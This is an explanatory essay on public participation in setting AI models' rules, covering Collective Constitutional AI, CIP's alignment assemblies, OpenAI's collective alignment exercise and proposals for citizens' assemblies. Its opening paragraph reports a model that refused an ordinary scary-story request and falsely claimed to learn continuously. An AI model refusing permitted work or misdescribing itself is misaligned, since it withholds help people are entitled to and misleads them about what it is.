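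Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained that it was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The Public model did less well on other prompts. It refused to tell a scary story, apparently because of a principle that favours the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it said that it learned continuously, while the Standard model correctly said that its knowledge was fixed by training. The researchers link the Public model's answer to a principle about learning from mistakes. If they are right, following that principle led the model to break several others about honesty.

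CIP called the experiment a success, and the legal article *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) treats it as proof that the public can write a constitution for AI. The experiment does show that public input can go through the whole process and produce a working model. But Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the models without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI, which means few other organisations could have repeated the experiment at the time.

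### Agreement on short statements

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggested that public participation in AI "could potentially transcend partisan divides". The votes are weak evidence for this, because agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from other people drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis also tends to show people statements that others have agreed with. By Gelauff's calculation, a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one with ten disagree votes, so a statement that starts badly has few chances to recover.

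A bigger problem is that most of the statements are easy to agree with. Almost anyone can support both honesty and kindness, but a chatbot asked to judge somebody's poor first novel may have to choose between them. The public constitution favours the response most likely to answer questions "without filter", and also the one least likely to cause harm. A participant could sincerely vote for both without considering which should take priority. Huang and colleagues say they did not address such conflicts and left them to the model.

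The vote included one hard trade-off. One statement was that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither achieved consensus across the two groups, so the organisers left both out. Huang and colleagues present these as examples of conflicting public statements, but both were seed statements that the organisers had written. The final text shows agreement partly because this filter removed the questions on which people were divided.

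*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers evidence that statements do not win support by being vague. In data from other deliberations, highly ambiguous statements did not win over people who were initially opposed, and they made supporters less enthusiastic. So the public's principles probably did not succeed through vagueness alone, though even a clear statement can leave out the trade-offs of following it.

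Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" because it finds patterns in votes on separate statements instead of having people work out a position together. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that dropped Polis after one trial because it saw no connection between the statements people supposedly agreed on. The votes are evidence that people liked particular statements. But participants never heard one another's reasons, so the process falls short of public deliberation, even though Anthropic describes it as "online deliberation". Huang and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They suggest letting participants deliberate, showing them examples of how a model behaves, and having them judge specific cases as well as general principles.

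Later research suggests that the text only partly determines a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles, a language model judge and a majority vote, and found that they picked the same response only 73% of the time. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on the principles but had no say in how the grader would apply them.

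*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that positively worded principles matched people's preferences better than negative ones, but models trained on Anthropic's constitution followed specific prohibitions better than broad positive ideals. The public's constitution could therefore be harder for a model to follow, since over half of it is positively worded. But the study used a small model and a simpler training method, so the result may not carry over. It also found that 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles worked about as well as the full set on safety tests, and better against attempts to trick the model, so matching the public's text to Anthropic's 95 ideas may have been unnecessary.

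Other researchers have used the public constitution to evaluate models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares models trained on human feedback, some of it selected or weighted to reflect the US population. An AI judge ranked their answers against the constitution's 75 principles, and the models with more representative feedback ranked above one trained on the full dataset. This is some evidence that who gives the feedback affects how well a model fits the public's principles, though the result depends on how the AI judge interpreted them.

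*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep disagreements in the text. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supported each and why. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement persisted after informed discussion, concerned values rather than facts, and divided social groups rather than just individuals. The two rejected statements about liberty and the common good might qualify, but an online vote without discussion could not establish that. Developers and deployers would decide what a model does with a contested provision. It could present both positions, follow the main version by default, or refer the decision to a human.

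## Who decides what happens to the public's answers

Whether the public's answers are used depends largely on the sponsor, the company, government or university that commissions the process and receives the result. A sponsor can adopt, change, postpone or ignore the result. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules but kept control of its commercial model's constitution. CIP ran several other alignment assemblies in 2023, and the partners in these differed a good deal in what they promised to do with the answers.

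### CIP's other assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists the question for each pilot and, for some of them, a promised use.

| Partner or participants | Question | Promised use |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers from the White House's Summit for Democracy | How will generative AI affect democracy? | None stated |
| OpenAI | Which risks and harms of language models does the US public want to measure and reduce? | To inform model evaluations, release criteria, standards and regulation |
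| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should a government ideas contest, and policy more broadly, respond to generative AI? | To structure the contest and enter policy over the next year |
| Creative Commons | How should the foundation respond to AI training on works under its licences? | None stated |

The Summit for Democracy pilot consulted policymakers, so it was barely public participation, and CIP names no institution that would act on their views. Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for sharing creative work, asked how it should respond to AI training. It could change its own policies based on the answers, but it has no control over the companies that train AI.

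The OpenAI pilot, in June 2023, used a wikisurvey, in which participants can add answers for others to rank. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said it went to a representative sample of about a thousand Americans. Before CIP had finished its report, Tang said that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust its models opaquely for everyone, and that people wanted the company to be more accountable to its users. OpenAI can use a ranked list of risks to decide what to test for, but accountability depends on who can object if the company tests badly or ignores what it finds.

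The partners chose this topic partly because the company could act on it. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports a discussion in which CIP's co-founder Divya Siddarth said that you can't simply ask people what evaluations they would design. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad called evaluations "actionable and important for AI companies". Asking about something the sponsor can change is sensible, but the partners promised only that the results would "inform" evaluations and release criteria, a promise that almost any outcome would have met.

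Taiwan's ministry made a firmer commitment, and the government had more power to carry it out. After the 2023 pilot, which covered topics including copyright, bias and public services, Taiwan held another alignment assembly in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements, many of them deepfakes. According to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about the problem, then chose a group of 447 people that matched the population. Matching corrects for characteristics such as age, but not for other differences between people who answer a text from the government and people who don't.

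The participants met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system showed transcripts, summarised the discussion and reminded quiet people to speak. Tang says the one rule was that each group had to find something everybody in it could live with. A single person could therefore block a proposal. If 10% of the population firmly rejects an idea, a random group of ten has about a 35% chance of including none of them, and if 20% reject it, the chance is about 11%. Discussion may persuade some of them, but the rule favours moderate proposals, and Tang notes that no group approved the most drastic ones.

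In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The timing suggests that the assembly had some influence, although a government alarmed by fraud might have proposed the same law anyway. Taiwan's is the only one of CIP's early partnerships in which the sponsor could help turn an answer into a rule binding other organisations.

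The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, also backed CIP's work. Its *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) records a recommended grant of $150,000 for "Alignment Assemblies for Legitimate AI Governance". CIP has since broadened its programme. CIP's Faisal Lalani presented its work as collective input, collective evaluation and collective intelligence at a meeting described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to* (2026).

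### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It drew on pilots with about 1,000 people for some of the changes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). That August, it reported a fuller exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025), for which it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

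Participants judged sample answers and never reviewed the Spec itself. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and produced four answers to each. Three were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking the answers, explaining the ranking and writing criteria for a good answer. This method avoids a weakness of Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants voted on general principles without seeing how a model would apply them. It also gave OpenAI control over the prompts and the answers.

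To compare people's choices with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, use the Spec to rank the same answers. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The match was close on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and weaker on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random choices would score 50%. The ranking model had also been trained on data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

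OpenAI then tried two methods of finding changes that would close the gaps. In the automated one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading every response becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

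OpenAI staff then reviewed everything internally, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI says that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions are less likely to succeed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main decisions.

| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
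|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted as a clarification | The old wording was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to its audience | Refused | Risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | Need for more research and product development |

The political clarification was modest. According to OwnYourAI, the old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new one allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", even about a specific politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. In these three cases, the company did what participants wanted only where their wishes fitted principles it already held.

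The refusal to help with tailored political persuasion is easy to defend, because somebody ranking answers one prompt at a time has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million different messages. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants judged without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. But OpenAI designed the task, and by leaving out these trade-offs it gave itself grounds to discount the answers. Nothing suggests that the company planned this, and it says future studies need to give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

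OpenAI calls the work an "early-stage experiment" and warns that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people can find those parts hard to interpret. It also admits that it did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. Even a fully transparent version, though, would have left the decision with the company's staff.

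Later documents confirm that arrangement. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the commitment that "humanity should be in control" of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. But employees control the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that a group drawn from different parts of the company approves it. OpenAI accurately describes collective alignment as one of several "public feedback mechanisms", since the people who give feedback can help improve the document but have no control over it.

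### Anthropic after Collective Constitutional AI

In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding a principle to Claude's constitution that encourages respect for disability rights, and credited its Collective Constitutional AI experiment as the source. This is an unusually clear example of uptake, because one can trace the rule from a public vote to a commercial model that anybody could use. But it was only one principle out of 75, and Anthropic chose which one to add.

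The company replaced that constitution in January 2026. According to Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote the new one with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the general public. Landemore campaigns for citizens' assemblies, so she is hardly neutral, but she also praises the earlier experiment as evidence that public input can improve a model.

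In 2025, Landemore writes, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took a week. They are a rich source on what users want, but users are only part of the affected public, and they were not asked to choose between rules. The 2023 participants were far fewer, about 1,000, but had more influence over an actual text.

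### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes an organisation look democratic while leaving its power intact. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers about it in a 2020 paper, before any of these companies had asked the public about its models. The charge can apply even to a company that sincerely wants to hear from people, if it gains a reputation for sharing power that it has kept.

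OpenAI's publicity is open to this charge. It introduced the 2025 exercise by saying that no single person or organisation should decide the ideal behaviour of AI for everyone, then described a process in which OpenAI made every final decision. But it also published the participants' data and explained two important refusals, and Anthropic published an account of its mistakes. Companies that wanted only favourable coverage would have had little reason to disclose these things.

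The sponsors and their partners reply that early experiments have to start small. In Andresen's account, Siddarth and her co-founder Saffron Huang argued that nobody yet knew what an effective process would look like, that the right design might vary with the problem, and that many pilots were needed to find out. That was a good answer in 2023, because handing the rules for a widely used product to an untested procedure would have been reckless.

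By 2026 the reply was less convincing, because the number of participants was no longer the obstacle. Landemore points to Anthropic's 81,000 interviews and to a forum Meta ran in 2022, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, which she advised, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop methods of public input. In her view it "never amounted to anything close" to what the company's reach could support.

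Companies still hand over little power. A sponsor could let a modest sample of the public settle one limited question, such as how readily a chatbot should decline to give an opinion, and promise beforehand to follow the answer or publish its reasons for rejecting it. OpenAI came close when it explained its rejections, but it had made no such promise. Companies have a serious reason to keep a veto over safety rules, since they answer for the harm their products cause and the participants do not. That reason is much weaker for questions of tone or style.

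### Proposals for a process without a corporate sponsor

Landemore's August 2026 essay would still begin with the companies, because only their products already reach hundreds of millions of people. She proposes three stages:

1. AI models question people around the world and draft, within months, a short statement of what AI should do and never do. The results would also show where regions disagree.
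2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies take up the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

This order ensures that at least a draft exists if AI develops very fast. If it doesn't, slower deliberation takes over. But the first stage would use the companies' models both to question the public and to combine the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that many of the models' answers reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy, and relies on the later stages to take ownership away from the companies, with the United Nations convening the final assembly.

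A month later Landemore and Tang, by then a senior research fellow at CIP, proposed something more independent. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) starts from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower progress that September, though neither company could safely slow down alone. The same is true of the United States and China, and American companies cite Chinese competition to argue against binding regulation at home.

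Landemore and Tang think this is a "stag hunt", a game in which all players do best by cooperating, but each cooperates only if it trusts the others to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A side that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 4*p* from slowing down, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. The task is to raise *p* above that level, because each side would then slow down out of self-interest, without being forced.

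Verification that the others are keeping to the pace could raise it, and so could a witness whom all parties believe. The two companies had promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which helps with verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI, but the 2026 essay gives the assembly a more specific job.

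The obvious objection to a global AI constitution is that neither companies nor states would have to obey it. Landemore concedes in her August essay that it would bind only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would invoke it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. They might also lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. But the same states and companies that the assembly was supposed to restrain would have to impose these sanctions, and a norm that gains weight "over decades" is of little use if the AI race may end within years.

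How damaging this is depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If all sides prefer a shared slowdown, a public verdict from a body they trust could help them coordinate, even if that body has no power to punish. But suppose one government expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, so that racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 to it. It would then race even if it were certain that the other side would slow down, and a public verdict could not change its mind. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their proposal works only if the governments in Washington and Beijing believe this too.

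The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to build public deliberation into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Connected by Data (2026), a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, helped launch the campaign there on the second day and serves as its interim secretariat. More than 30 organisations support it, according to the campaign's website. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies argues that without public involvement, both the spread of AI and attempts to govern it will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

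The campaign would connect local assemblies with global deliberation and feed what people say into the Dialogue. In September 2026 it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for the local assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several possible designs. In one, a network of partners would hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the findings in a global report. In another, an expert body would pay existing assemblies to take on questions about AI. A standing assembly on climate change, for example, could consider AI's environmental impact.

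No AI company would set the question or receive the answer, which removes the main source of suspicion about the corporate exercises. But for now, campaigners whom the public did not choose either would write the toolkit and the global report. The Dialogue is also a weak place to send recommendations, because governments that attend do not undertake to adopt anything. Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* describes it as a platform for discussion, and *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a space where governments and others deliberate.

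The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. With a continuing citizens' track, participants could at least keep pursuing a question between meetings and ask governments what they had done about it. The local assemblies may be more likely to see their recommendations adopted, because a town council or school board controls some decisions about AI outright, and participants can vote against its members if it ignores them.
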